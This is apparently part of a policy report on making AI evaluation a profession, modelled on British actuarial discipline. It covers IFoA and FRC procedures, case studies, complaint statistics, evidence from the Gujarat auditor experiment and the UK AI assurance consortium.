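AI evaluators could set up voluntary oversight without waiting for a law, and some proposals would make an audit standards board the overseer. Evaluators would first need a professional body able to sign an agreement and discipline its members. The overseer should publish its recommendations and the replies to them in full, because without legal powers it would depend on clients and governments noticing when evaluators ignored it.

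## How complaints against actuaries are investigated and punished

The IFoA deals with most complaints about actuaries under a Disciplinary Scheme that took effect on 1 August 2023. Members approved it in autumn 2022 with more than 85% of the votes, though only about 9% of those entitled to vote took part. Williams (2023), chair of the committee that oversees discipline, explained in *Accessible, proportionate and efficient* that the old procedure could take too much time over less serious cases. The new one lets the IFoA drop weak complaints early and settle simple ones quickly when the member admits misconduct.

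### What counts as misconduct

The IFoA's *Disciplinary Scheme of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries* defines misconduct as conduct that "falls significantly short" of the standards of behaviour, integrity, competence or professional judgement that other members or the public might reasonably expect. The scheme applies to members' private lives as well as their work, and the IFoA can still pursue former members for what they did while they belonged. In the IFoA's *Final adjudication panel determination Mr Birmingham* (2023), a panel invited a pension scheme actuary who had retired in 2018 to accept a reprimand and a £2,500 fine.

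An actuary can be wrong without committing misconduct. Suppose the actuary at Hardy's insurer chose a ratio of 1.40, gave the board good reasons and disclosed the alternatives. If the right ratio turned out to be 1.50, the reserve would be 795 too low. A panel would still have to consider whether a competent actuary could have chosen 1.40 with the information available then, and it would probably clear this actuary. A chief actuary who used 1.33 to please the finance director and hid this from the board would face a much stronger case for misconduct, because integrity is part of the test.

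### A complaint's route through the IFoA

| Panel | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment Panel | One IFoA member and one lay person | Turn a complaint away, if both agree |
| Disciplinary Orders Panel | One IFoA member and one lay person | Approve a penalty that the accused member has already accepted |
| Adjudication Panel | Three people, with at least one IFoA member and one lay person | Dismiss the case, offer a penalty or refer the case to a tribunal |
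| Disciplinary Tribunal Panel | Three people, with at least one of each, or five, with at least two of each | Decide whether there was misconduct and impose any penalty |
| Appeals Tribunal Panel | Three or five people, mostly lay, with a legally qualified lay chair | Confirm, change or overturn the decision |

Suppose the junior actuary at Hardy's insurer reports the chief actuary to the IFoA. The Head of Disciplinary Investigations, who works for the institute, normally assesses a complaint within seven days. The IFoA's *Disciplinary Scheme of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries Regulations* give three grounds for rejecting a complaint: it could not amount to misconduct even if it were true, there is no reasonable prospect of proving it, or another body or a court should consider it first. The head can reject a complaint only if an Assessment Panel agrees. If the panel's two members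 are split, the IFoA must investigate. If the complaint is rejected, the complainant has 14 days to ask for a review by a new panel.

The complaint about the chief actuary should easily qualify for investigation. A case manager then investigates, with help from an experienced actuary if necessary. The chief actuary has to cooperate, but can withhold legally privileged documents and evidence that might incriminate them. If the public needs protection in the meantime, the case manager can ask for an interim order suspending the chief actuary's practising certificate or membership. Without such an order, an actuary under investigation can renew a certificate. Interim orders are the main remedy for this problem, but the IFoA applied for none in the two years to May 2025.

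When the investigation ends, the case manager sends the facts to an Adjudication Panel, which meets in private and works from documents. The panel decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient on first examination. If there is, the panel can invite the member to accept a finding of misconduct and a penalty, such as a reprimand, a fine of up to £10,000 or a period of supervised practice. It can't expel a current member. If the member doesn't accept within 28 days, the case goes to a tribunal. If the panel dismisses the case, the complainant can ask an independent lawyer to review that decision.

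The chief actuary's case would probably go to a tribunal, because the Adjudication Panel's penalties would be too light. Under the IFoA's *Sanctions Guidance* (2023), panels should consider the mildest penalty first and move up until they reach an adequate one, but dishonesty will usually lead to expulsion. Tribunals normally sit in public. The IFoA has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that misconduct is more likely than not. The tribunal can impose an unlimited fine, withdraw a practising certificate, bar the actuary from holding one for up to five years, or expel them for up to five years. An expelled actuary can apply to rejoin. Either side can appeal if an independent lawyer finds that it has an arguable case.

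A disciplined actuary can have to pay more in costs than in fines. The IFoA charges a fixed £300 when a member agrees to a Disciplinary Order, and asks for £1,500 when an Adjudication Panel finds a prima facie case, although its real costs are almost certainly higher. Costs can be much larger at a tribunal, where one Fellow who had posted offensive material on social media was reprimanded, fined £2,000 and made to pay £13,604 in costs. The low early charges make the process affordable, but they also give an actuary with a reasonable defence a motive to accept a finding of misconduct.

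### When the FRC takes the case

The FRC can open a case only if the matter seems important to the UK public interest and there are reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct. Its definition of misconduct resembles the IFoA's but also includes conduct likely to bring discredit on the actuary or the profession. The current version of the FRC's *Actuarial Scheme* (2026), which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires the FRC to consider whether the matter appears to cause serious public concern or damage confidence in the profession.

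The IFoA must refer cases that it thinks meet the public-interest condition, and the FRC normally decides within two months whether to accept them. The FRC can also take over a case on its own initiative, and the IFoA must then suspend its investigation. The IFoA's rules require the FRC to do this before an Adjudication Panel reaches a decision or the member chooses to go straight to a tribunal, so the FRC can't wait to see whether the panel is too lenient.

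The FRC's Executive Counsel, a lawyer, runs the investigation. To bring a formal complaint, the Executive Counsel must believe that a tribunal has a realistic prospect of finding against the actuary and that a hearing is desirable in the public interest. The actuary receives a draft of the complaint and has eight weeks to respond. A lawyer chairs the tribunal, and actuaries hold one seat out of three or two out of five, whereas members of the institute can hold two seats on an IFoA tribunal of three. The FRC's tribunals use the same standard of proof as the IFoA's and have a similar range of penalties, but they can also order an actuary to repay a client's fees. Only the actuary can appeal, and an appeal can't lead to a heavier penalty.

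The Executive Counsel can settle with the actuary at any time before the final decision. The actuary admits specific misconduct and agrees to a penalty. An independent lawyer must approve the terms, unless the tribunal already has the case, in which case the tribunal must approve them. Settling is quicker than a full hearing, but the public gets an account that both sides negotiated, and nobody cross-examines the actuary.

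### Richard Jones and Guinness Peat Group

Richard Jones became a Fellow in 2002 and led a team of 15 at a consultancy. The consultancy advised Guinness Peat Group (GPG), a listed investment company that later became Coats Group. GPG had bought businesses with three defined benefit pension schemes, which had about 30,000 members in total. Two people with significant roles at GPG were also trustees of the schemes.

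GPG and the schemes' members had opposing interests. According to the FRC's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Settlement Agreement and Particulars of Fact and Misconduct*, GPG wanted to persuade the trustees to adopt funding and investment plans that would keep its contributions down. It also wanted a "firewall", so that each scheme could claim only on the company responsible for funding it, not on the rest of the group. In a 2003 email, Jones wrote that if the figures looked bad or the trustees were difficult, GPG would make a judgement and "let the pension fund sink".

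From September 2005 to March 2012, Jones advised both GPG and the two executives in their role as trustees. The FRC (2021) found that he had received confidential trustee documents without making sure he was entitled to see them. All three schemes had been well funded when GPG bought the businesses. By 2012 they were about £1.14 billion short of what an insurer would have charged to take over their pensions.

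The FRC found no evidence that Jones's misconduct had directly caused members any loss, though it could have increased the risk of one. It accepted that he had not been dishonest and had gained nothing financially. But it found that he had acted deliberately, because he knew he should not help the trustees when his advice might influence them. The settlement included no findings against GPG or the trustees.

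Jones received a severe reprimand and a £100,000 fine but was not excluded from the IFoA. The FRC took off 10% for mitigating factors and 25% for settling, which left £65,000 to pay over two years. Jones paid less partly because the case had taken so long. The FRC had not opened it until July 2016, and the mitigating factors included that the misconduct had ended eight years earlier and that he had been under investigation for four years.

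The FRC's published account names Jones but calls the consultancy that employed him "Adviser 5".

### The Deloitte actuary and the Equity syndicate

James Rakow, an associate partner at Deloitte, signed actuarial opinions for Syndicate 218, an insurer in the Lloyd's market. Equity Syndicate Management Limited managed the syndicate. Its Australian parent had to rescue it after poor reserving and a surge in motor claims, according to Insurance Times' *Individuals fined and former Equity Syndicate director banned by watchdog*.

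The FRC made no finding of misconduct for 2007, but Rakow admitted misconduct over his opinions for 2008 and 2009. The FRC's *James Rakow sanctioned in disciplinary case relating to Equity Syndicate Management Limited* (2017) explains that his failings had left him in no position to sign them. The main question was therefore whether Rakow had a proper basis for his opinions, which a panel can judge without knowing the correct reserve. A tribunal could judge an AI evaluator in the same way, by asking whether the evaluator's tests were enough to support its report.

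Rakow received a severe reprimand and a fine of £75,200, and agreed to pay £400,000, more than five times the fine, towards the FRC's costs, according to Gangcuangco's *Deloitte partner fined over advice to Lloyd’s insurer*. The fine would have been £100,000, but the FRC reduced it partly because Rakow had an unblemished record and had not repeated the misconduct. Insurance Times' *Case over legacy ERS reserving debacle continues as Deloitte partner fined* reported that the investigation took five years.

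A tribunal also found serious mistakes in KPMG's audits of the reserves. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in relation to Equity Syndicate Management Limited* (2019) records a £6 million fine, a severe reprimand and an extra internal review of insurance audits for the firm. Two auditors were fined £100,000 each.

### Why actuarial firms are out of reach

The FRC could fine KPMG because its disciplinary scheme for accountants covers firms. According to its *Actuarial Scheme* web page, the FRC does not investigate the conduct of actuarial firms. It made no finding about Deloitte's part in the Equity case, and could not have made one under the Actuarial Scheme.

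Pursuing individuals gives actuaries a strong motive to refuse a bad instruction, because they could lose their careers and can't blame a committee for the result. It also lets a tribunal stop an actuary from doing the same work again. The FRC's *Sanctions against former Chief Financial Officer and Actuaries of RSA Insurance Ireland* (2017) reports that one actuary accepted a fine and a three-year ban on holding a practising certificate.

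But firms set the fees and deadlines, decide who reviews the work, and choose which clients to keep. Jones led a team for years at a firm that GPG was paying, and the disciplinary scheme could not examine whether his employer should have stopped him. The IFoA's accreditation scheme for employers is voluntary, so it doesn't fill this gap.

The gap would matter even more for AI evaluators, who often work in teams and publish under an organisation's name. A disciplinary system modelled on the actuarial one would need a named person to sign each evaluation. It would also need some power over the organisation, or an evaluation company could replace whoever was punished and carry on as before.

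### Three complaints about divorce reports

Most IFoA cases are much smaller than these. When a couple divorces, they may need an actuary to work out how to divide their pensions fairly. In one case, a member of the public complained about an actuary whose report contained errors. The actuary failed to take responsibility for the errors or to communicate properly with the person who complained. An Adjudication Panel found a prima facie case, and the actuary, who had since left the IFoA, accepted a reprimand and a £2,000 fine.

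The IFoA's *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025* includes two other complaints about divorce reports. In one, another actuary complained that a report contained errors. An Assessment Panel decided the allegation could not amount to misconduct even if true, and a second panel agreed. In the other, a member of the public alleged that an actuary had made a calculation error and ignored the risk of redundancy. An Adjudication Panel dismissed the case.

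Of the three actuaries, the IFoA punished only the one it described as failing to take responsibility for the mistakes. It gives only a sentence on each complaint, though, and the errors may have differed in seriousness. The outcomes fit a test that requires a significant failure, not just a wrong number. Under that test, someone can lose money because of an actuary's mistake without the IFoA finding misconduct. That person would have to seek compensation elsewhere, since none of the IFoA's listed penalties includes any.

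### How many complaints there are

The IFoA received 13 complaints in the year to May 2025, or about one for every 2,600 of its roughly 34,000 members. It accepted eight for investigation, or about one for every 4,250 members. Five were about Fellows and three about students. Seven of these members lived in the UK and one in Nepal.

These numbers are lower than the average of 17 allegations a year that Williams gave in 2023, but the two aren't directly comparable because under the new scheme a complaint becomes an "allegation" only if the IFoA accepts it for investigation. The number of complaints is probably a better comparison. It averaged 18 a year over the two years to May 2025, with 23 in the first year and 13 in the second. The FRC reported no increase during 2025.

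The IFoA does not say what each of the eight accepted complaints was about, but it does list every case its panels considered during the year, including some that began as early as 2020. There were 13, counting linked cases against one person as one.

| Subject | Cases |
|---|---|
| False documents for exam exemptions, or sharing an exam paper | 3 |
| Pensions-on-divorce reports | 2 |
| Criminal convictions | 2 |
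| Offensive social media posts | 2 |
| Breaking the rules of India's actuarial institute | 2 |
| Personal financial dealings | 2 |

Only the two divorce cases were clearly about the quality of actuarial work. None of the descriptions mentions an insurer's reserves or a pension scheme's valuation, the judgements that the practising certificates and technical standards are mainly meant to protect.

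The IFoA's summary table shows three cases in which an Adjudication Panel found misconduct and the member accepted the finding, but the text gives two. The third probably involved a former student who had falsified documents and impersonated their wife to get insurance. The panel offered a reprimand, a £7,500 fine and a two-year exclusion, but the former student refused, so the case went to a tribunal. The IFoA also marks the dismissed divorce case "Invitation accepted", although a panel that dismisses a case has no penalty to offer.

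Few cases reach a tribunal, but those that do are often appealed. The IFoA's *Determinations* lists four tribunal decisions from 2025. Three went to appeal, where panels upheld two and changed one.

### Advice and discipline in the United States

The ABCD, the American disciplinary board, can counsel an actuary about a lesser problem instead of recommending a penalty. It also advises actuaries who ask for guidance. In 2025 it had 114 such requests, compared with 24 open inquiries.

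The 24 inquiries cannot be compared directly with the IFoA's 13 complaints, because they include cases left over from earlier years. An actuary who requests guidance before signing an opinion may avoid misconduct altogether, and the board learns from these requests which rules people find difficult, even when nobody complains. But some actuaries may be reluctant to describe a problem to a body that could later investigate them.

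AI evaluators could set up a guidance service of this kind long before they were ready to run a tribunal. It would need experienced people and a promise of confidentiality, but no power to punish anyone. Its records would also help in writing the first code of conduct, by showing which situations evaluators struggle with.

### Good conduct or weak detection?

Thirteen complaints a year could mean that actuaries behave well. They spend years qualifying and have a valuable title to lose, and many have colleagues who check their work. Checks on the disciplinary system have also been favourable. The *Annual Report of the Disciplinary Committee* (Simpson and Heath, 2025) describes a review of ten closed cases by a committee member, who was very positive about how the IFoA had handled them. The FRC made no formal recommendations about discipline in 2024. The IFoA's *Disciplinary Committee Minutes*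 (2026) mention early signs that the new scheme has reduced unnecessary investigations, and a full review is planned for the autumn.

This evidence covers only complaints that the IFoA received, so it can't show how much misconduct went unreported. The committee has also found the numbers too low to establish trends.

The subjects of the complaints suggest that detection of bad work is weak. A former husband or wife may lose money if a divorce report is wrong, and so has a strong reason to check it. Policyholders rarely see the detailed work behind their insurer's reserves, and few could find a mistake in it. If complaints reflected the amount of bad work in each field, at least a few would be about reserves and pension valuations. Divorce work may be worse, for example because more of the actuaries who do it work alone, but it would have to be much worse to explain why there are no complaints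 about the other fields.

Actuaries also seem to report each other less often than one would expect from the Code. Other actuaries made 17 complaints in the year to May 2024 but only four in the following year. Employers, who are in the best position to notice poor work, made one complaint in those two years. They may prefer to correct the work quietly or dismiss the actuary. This can protect the client, but the actuary can then repeat the poor work at another firm.

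The big cases came to light late. Lloyd's censured the Equity syndicate's managers in January 2012, more than two years after the last year in question, and the FRC began investigating Rakow around that time. The FRC opened its case against Jones almost 11 years after he began advising both sides and four years after he stopped. An actuary whose poor work never leads to a visible failure may never face an investigation.

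Weak detection is therefore the better explanation for the lack of complaints about reserves and pension valuations, but that doesn't mean misconduct in those fields is common. Much poor work also falls short of misconduct, and auditors and regulators can correct it without complaining to the IFoA. The IFoA seems to accept that awareness is part of the problem, since its *Disciplinary Committee minutes 25 June 2025* (2025) list better awareness and understanding of the disciplinary process among the committee's aims for the year.

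An anonymous survey of actuaries would be a cheap way to find out whether they had seen apparent misconduct in the past year, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. Some answers would reflect misunderstandings or grudges. But if hundreds of actuaries described serious cases and only a handful had reported them, good conduct could not explain the low numbers.

A random check of finished work would be stronger evidence. Independent actuaries could read the working papers behind 300 signed opinions, without knowing who wrote them, and record any failure serious enough to count as misconduct. If 1% of all opinions had such a failure, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. If each of the 1,082 certificate holders signed one opinion a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about 11 serious cases a year, more than the IFoA now accepts for investigation on all subjects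 combined. Finding no failures in the sample would make a rate that high unlikely, though a few bad opinions could still be missed.

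## Evidence on whether credentials, standards and discipline improve professional judgement

Complaint numbers can't show whether the actuarial system makes anyone's estimates better. A good test would randomly assign insurers either a qualified, regulated actuary or an equally able person with no credential, then compare whose reserves proved more accurate. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead compared qualified actuaries who work under different pressures and studied similar questions in other occupations.

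### The 2003 credibility dispute

In November 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which assesses insurers' financial strength, published a report titled "Insurance Actuaries: A Crisis of Credibility". *S&P Report Blasts Actuaries* (Mogel, 2003) reports that American property and casualty insurers had added $11.6 billion to their reserves in 2001 and $22 billion in 2002, and that S&P expected the 2003 figure to be higher still. Steve Dreyer, an S&P analyst, called the actuaries' record "abysmal" and the reserves they had approved "wildly inaccurate". His colleague Sid Ghosh complained in Canadian Underwriter's *S&P slams actuaries for industry reserve issues* (2003) that many companies expressed great confidence in their figures, then gave a completely different account six months later.

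The American Academy of Actuaries replied within days, in a news release headed *Standard & Poor's study on insurance actuaries "fundamentally flawed"* (2003). Its official response accused S&P of misunderstanding both reserve estimates and uncertainty. A columnist found the tone "defensive and condescending" (PropertyCasualty360's *Actuaries: Let Conscience Guide You*, 2004). Paul Lacko, editor of the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The Actuarial Review*, compared actuaries there to weather forecasters, who can't guarantee that a forecast will be close (2004). He added that actuaries very often come close to the bull's eye, but gave no figures.

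By May 2004 S&P was putting more of the blame on insurers' managers. Mark Puccia, one of its managing directors, told Canadian Underwriter (2004) that uncertainty explained some of the error but that "a good deal" came from deliberate earnings management. By then commercial insurers had added more than $40 billion to their reserves in two years. They had also released $5 billion from their reserves for 2002 accidents, which S&P thought might be premature (Claims Journal, 2004).

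The Academy was right that a reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong. But if the errors had been independent bad luck, some insurers would have guessed too high and others too low, and their errors would have roughly cancelled out. Instead, Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, found that the American insurers they studied had reserved too little on average in every year from 1999 to 2003, and too much in every year from 2004 to 2010. This could have an innocent explanation, such as an unexpected rise in court awards that affected every insurer. Totals for the whole industry can't separate bad luck from pressure by managers, so it is more useful to compare insurers that had different reasons to want a low number.

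### Does it matter who signs?

Weiss and colleagues compared each insurer's original estimate of its claims with its revised estimate five years later. Nationwide, for example, put its total claims at $35.86 billion at the end of 2006. By 2011 it had cut the estimate for the same claims to $35.69 billion, so it had over-reserved by about $170 million. The researchers calculated this error as a percentage of each company's assets for 7,455 company-years between 1999 and 2010, and checked whether the actuary who signed the reserve opinion was an employee or an outsider.

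They separated financially weak insurers, which had failed at least four of the regulators' twelve ratio tests, from healthy ones. A weak insurer has more to gain from a low reserve because it makes the company look better capitalised. They then matched companies that used in-house actuaries with similar companies that used external ones.

Among weak insurers without publicly traded shares, those with an in-house signer set reserves lower by 3% of assets, or about $19 million for a company with $631 million of assets. Among healthy ones, the gap was only 0.3%. There was no gap among weak insurers with publicly traded shares, perhaps because investors were watching them.

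We would expect this if managers pressure their own actuaries when the company is in trouble. But the insurers chose their actuaries, and a manager who wanted a low reserve might have chosen an employee for that reason. Matching companies on size and type of business can't remove this problem. The external actuaries were not fully independent either, because the insurers hired them.

A Canadian study, *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2012), found no such gap in data from 1995 to 2010. Employees and consultants showed no systematic difference in the size or direction of their errors, and the study concluded that both groups were objective. Canadian actuaries may well have been under less pressure. However, the gap also disappeared in the American data when Weiss and colleagues pooled all their insurers without matching them, and an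 average across mostly healthy companies can mask a problem at the weak ones.

*Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) covers only in-house actuaries in the United States from 2007 to 2014. Some were also company officers, who help to run the business and often have bonuses tied to its performance. This is a milder form of the conflict at Equitable Life, where one man was both chief actuary and chief executive. The officers under-reserved more often than the other in-house actuaries, and their reserves differed in ways that fitted the company's tax and earnings incentives. Both groups over-reserved on average, but the officers did so by less than half as much, so their average was closer to the correct amount even though their judgement seems to have been less independent.

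The actuary's employer may matter as well. *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management* (Gaver and Paterson, 2001) studied the reserves that 465 insurers set in 1993. Weak insurers tended to under-reserve, but this tendency almost disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from one of the Big Six, the largest accounting firms of the time. Actuaries from other firms made less difference. Gaver and Paterson suggest that Big Six actuaries were more aware that the auditor could be sued. Insurers that wanted to under-reserve may also have avoided the Big Six.

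All the actuaries in the American studies had to meet professional qualification requirements before they could sign, so the studies have no uncredentialed comparison group and can't show what the credential adds. They do suggest that qualified people who follow the same standards give different answers when their employers want different answers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution auditors in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

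The old system already had many of the features that people propose for a new profession. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

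The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for four changes and left the rest in the old system.

| Old system | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The factory chose its auditor. | The researchers assigned an auditor at random. |
| The factory paid a negotiated fee, 24,000 rupees on average. | A central fund paid a flat fee averaging 45,000 rupees. |
| The regulator rarely checked the auditor's work. | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings, typically ten days later. |
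| Accuracy did not affect pay. | In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

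The changes cut these false readings by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system than under the old one. Their staff had the same degrees and certificates under both, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors.

Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the estimated fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it was about half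 as large.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that combine some of the experiment's ideas, including random assignment, with features of a more conventional profession. These include a certification exam, a public register and a code of conduct, with permanent debarment as a possible penalty for misconduct. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and still list audits assigned by the inspected company among an auditor's tasks. If companies can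 pick or pay their own auditors, much of the old problem could return.

### Does training or a licence help?

In Gujarat the researchers changed auditors' incentives but not their skills. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides evidence on skill from nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. The auditors looked for problems such as dangerous conditions and illegal working practices. Teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations. So did auditors who had been to the factory before, all-male teams, and teams paid by the factory.

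Training probably helps auditors find problems, but this study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Auditors were not assigned to factories at random, so the more experienced teams may have gone to worse factories, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. Nobody re-checked the factories either, so a longer list of violations might come from a more careful auditor or from one who reports trivial faults.

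American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences in timing and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%. This is good evidence that a licence can improve quality, at least where some practitioners have little or no training and their mistakes can kill.

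Modern results are less encouraging. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied an American website where people hire tradespeople for home improvements. Stricter licensing went with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. They also paid more attention to reviews than to whether someone had a licence.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license more than others. They estimate that customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80% of the price increase. After also counting workers' training costs, they estimate an overall loss of 12% of the value the occupation creates for workers and consumers.

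So the evidence that licensing raises prices is stronger than the evidence that it raises quality. But customer satisfaction is a poor measure of some kinds of quality. A customer can tell whether an electrician was polite and punctual but may not find out about bad wiring for ten years. Policyholders have the same difficulty judging an insurer's reserves, and so would anyone relying on an AI evaluator's report. The midwife study avoided this problem by counting deaths.

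### Which parts have causal evidence behind them?

Duflo and colleagues have strong causal evidence for the combined effect of their four changes. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. If a factory could still choose its auditor, for example, a firm known for leniency would keep getting work despite the re-checks. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but whose work was never checked could simply keep the money.

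The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the re-checking. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers introduced it for every reformed factory at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, probably because they realised that someone might check those too.

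The experiment can't show what the threat of decertification achieved, because the regulator could decertify auditors under both systems. That threat didn't prevent widespread false reporting under the old system, where the regulator had little chance of catching anyone.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on American public companies' accounts after a series of scandals, is another test. In their matched sample, Weiss and colleagues found that weak public insurers with external actuaries reserved more cautiously after the Act, while those with in-house actuaries did not change measurably. They take this as a sign that the law affected external actuaries more. But in their larger, unmatched sample both groups became more cautious, by about 3% of assets each, so that conclusion depends heavily on which companies they include. They also cite a 2020 study by Ma and Pope,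 which found that the Act had no effect on the accuracy of public insurers' reserves.

None of these studies tests a professional tribunal. The IFoA has so few cases about the quality of actuarial work that researchers would struggle to measure whether punishing one actuary makes others more careful.

The British actuarial system therefore relies most on measures with the least causal evidence behind them, such as exams and tribunals. Insurers generally choose and pay their actuaries, and neither the IFoA nor the FRC routinely recalculates a sample of reserves. The exams and tribunals may still help. Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, and an actuary with a valuable title to lose and an auditor asking questions is much less likely to invent figures. But a designer of a system for AI evaluators would have better evidence for independent assignment, independent payment and re-checking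 than for another exam.

### When the truth may never arrive

In most of these studies, researchers could compare the professional's opinion with later evidence. The insurers' claims developed over five years, and the engineering colleges could measure a factory's pollution again within days. An opinion that an AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because the model may do no harm even if the opinion was careless.

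Suppose careless evaluators approve models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while careful ones approve models with a 0.1% chance. After 50 approvals each, the careless group would have about a 60% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful group. Most likely, neither group would have had a disaster, even though the careless group's models were ten times as dangerous. A regulator couldn't use that record to decide whom to strike off, or to pay bonuses for accuracy like those in the Gujarat study.

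Re-checking could still catch some bad work. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or spend longer on elicitation to look for abilities the first team missed. That would expose invented results and careless testing, which were the main problems in Gujarat. It would not show whether the tests predicted disaster well. Two teams trained in the same methods could also miss the same danger, much as hundreds of insurers reserved too little in the same five years.

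## Proposals to make AI evaluation a profession

The UK government plans to start with individual evaluators. Researchers and evaluators have proposed starting instead with standards or with the organisations that carry out evaluations. In Gujarat, auditors' degrees and certificates did little good while the factories they audited chose and paid them. A plan for AI evaluators therefore also needs to settle who hires them and who re-checks their work.

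### Why Britain is starting with people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individuals, give a quality mark to processes such as bias audits, or accredit firms.

It decided that the market was not ready for the second and third. Assurance firms combine different tests for different clients, and experts still disagree about how to do many of these tests. A quality mark could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slower to improve their methods. It could also be expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms is also difficult, because there are few technical standards to judge them against and their services vary too much for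 one set of requirements.

The government thought certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term. Either would give customers a quick way to judge a firm's staff and newcomers a route into the work. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms were training their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

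But the lack of agreed methods also makes it hard to test people. The government accepts part of this, saying it may be too early to set up a regulated body and a professional standard.

A better argument for starting with people is that rules of conduct don't depend on settled methods. Evaluators can promise to disclose who paid them and to report the tests they ran, even if they disagree about which tests are best. By that argument, a register of evaluators with a code of conduct would be more useful at this stage than an exam.

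### What the consortium will produce

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has five things to deliver in that year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that practitioners need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration
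- a statement of what information evaluators need from the companies they examine
- recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and win formal recognition

A certification scheme would come later. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely place to start, because auditing is the most mature part of the market. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, runs the consortium's industry advisory group.

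The list does not include a complaints procedure or a tribunal. BCS thinks practitioners will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register, but somebody will have to decide when to remove a name from it. If the consortium leaves that until later, early registrants could use the register in their marketing before anyone can strike them off. The IFoA avoids this by subjecting even its students to discipline.

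BCS also has an interest in the result, because it awards chartered status in IT and has called for AI practitioners to be professionally registered and "ideally Chartered" (BCS). That is a reasonable background for the job, and the IFoA similarly examines, represents and disciplines its own members. But the FRC oversees the IFoA, and the consortium's published plans include no equivalent oversight.

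The founding members are mostly experts in standards and quality. Besides BCS, they are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. The AI Security Institute and METR are not founding members, although the consortium also has observers. A code written mainly for bias audits and management systems might be little help to someone testing whether a model can assist with a biological attack.

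### What practitioners said

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American one, had already asked practitioners what a profession would need. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports 15 interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, with people including AI auditors, model evaluators, writers of technical standards and sellers of training or certificates.

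The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about an AI system and the organisation behind it, and that the work needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They disagreed about how much of each it needs, and some favoured teams of specialists over individuals who know a little of everything. The skills vary even within AI. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

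Most wanted agreed standards but disliked some of the existing ones. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. The auditor said the standard was not very useful if there was room to "build a Walmart between the two".

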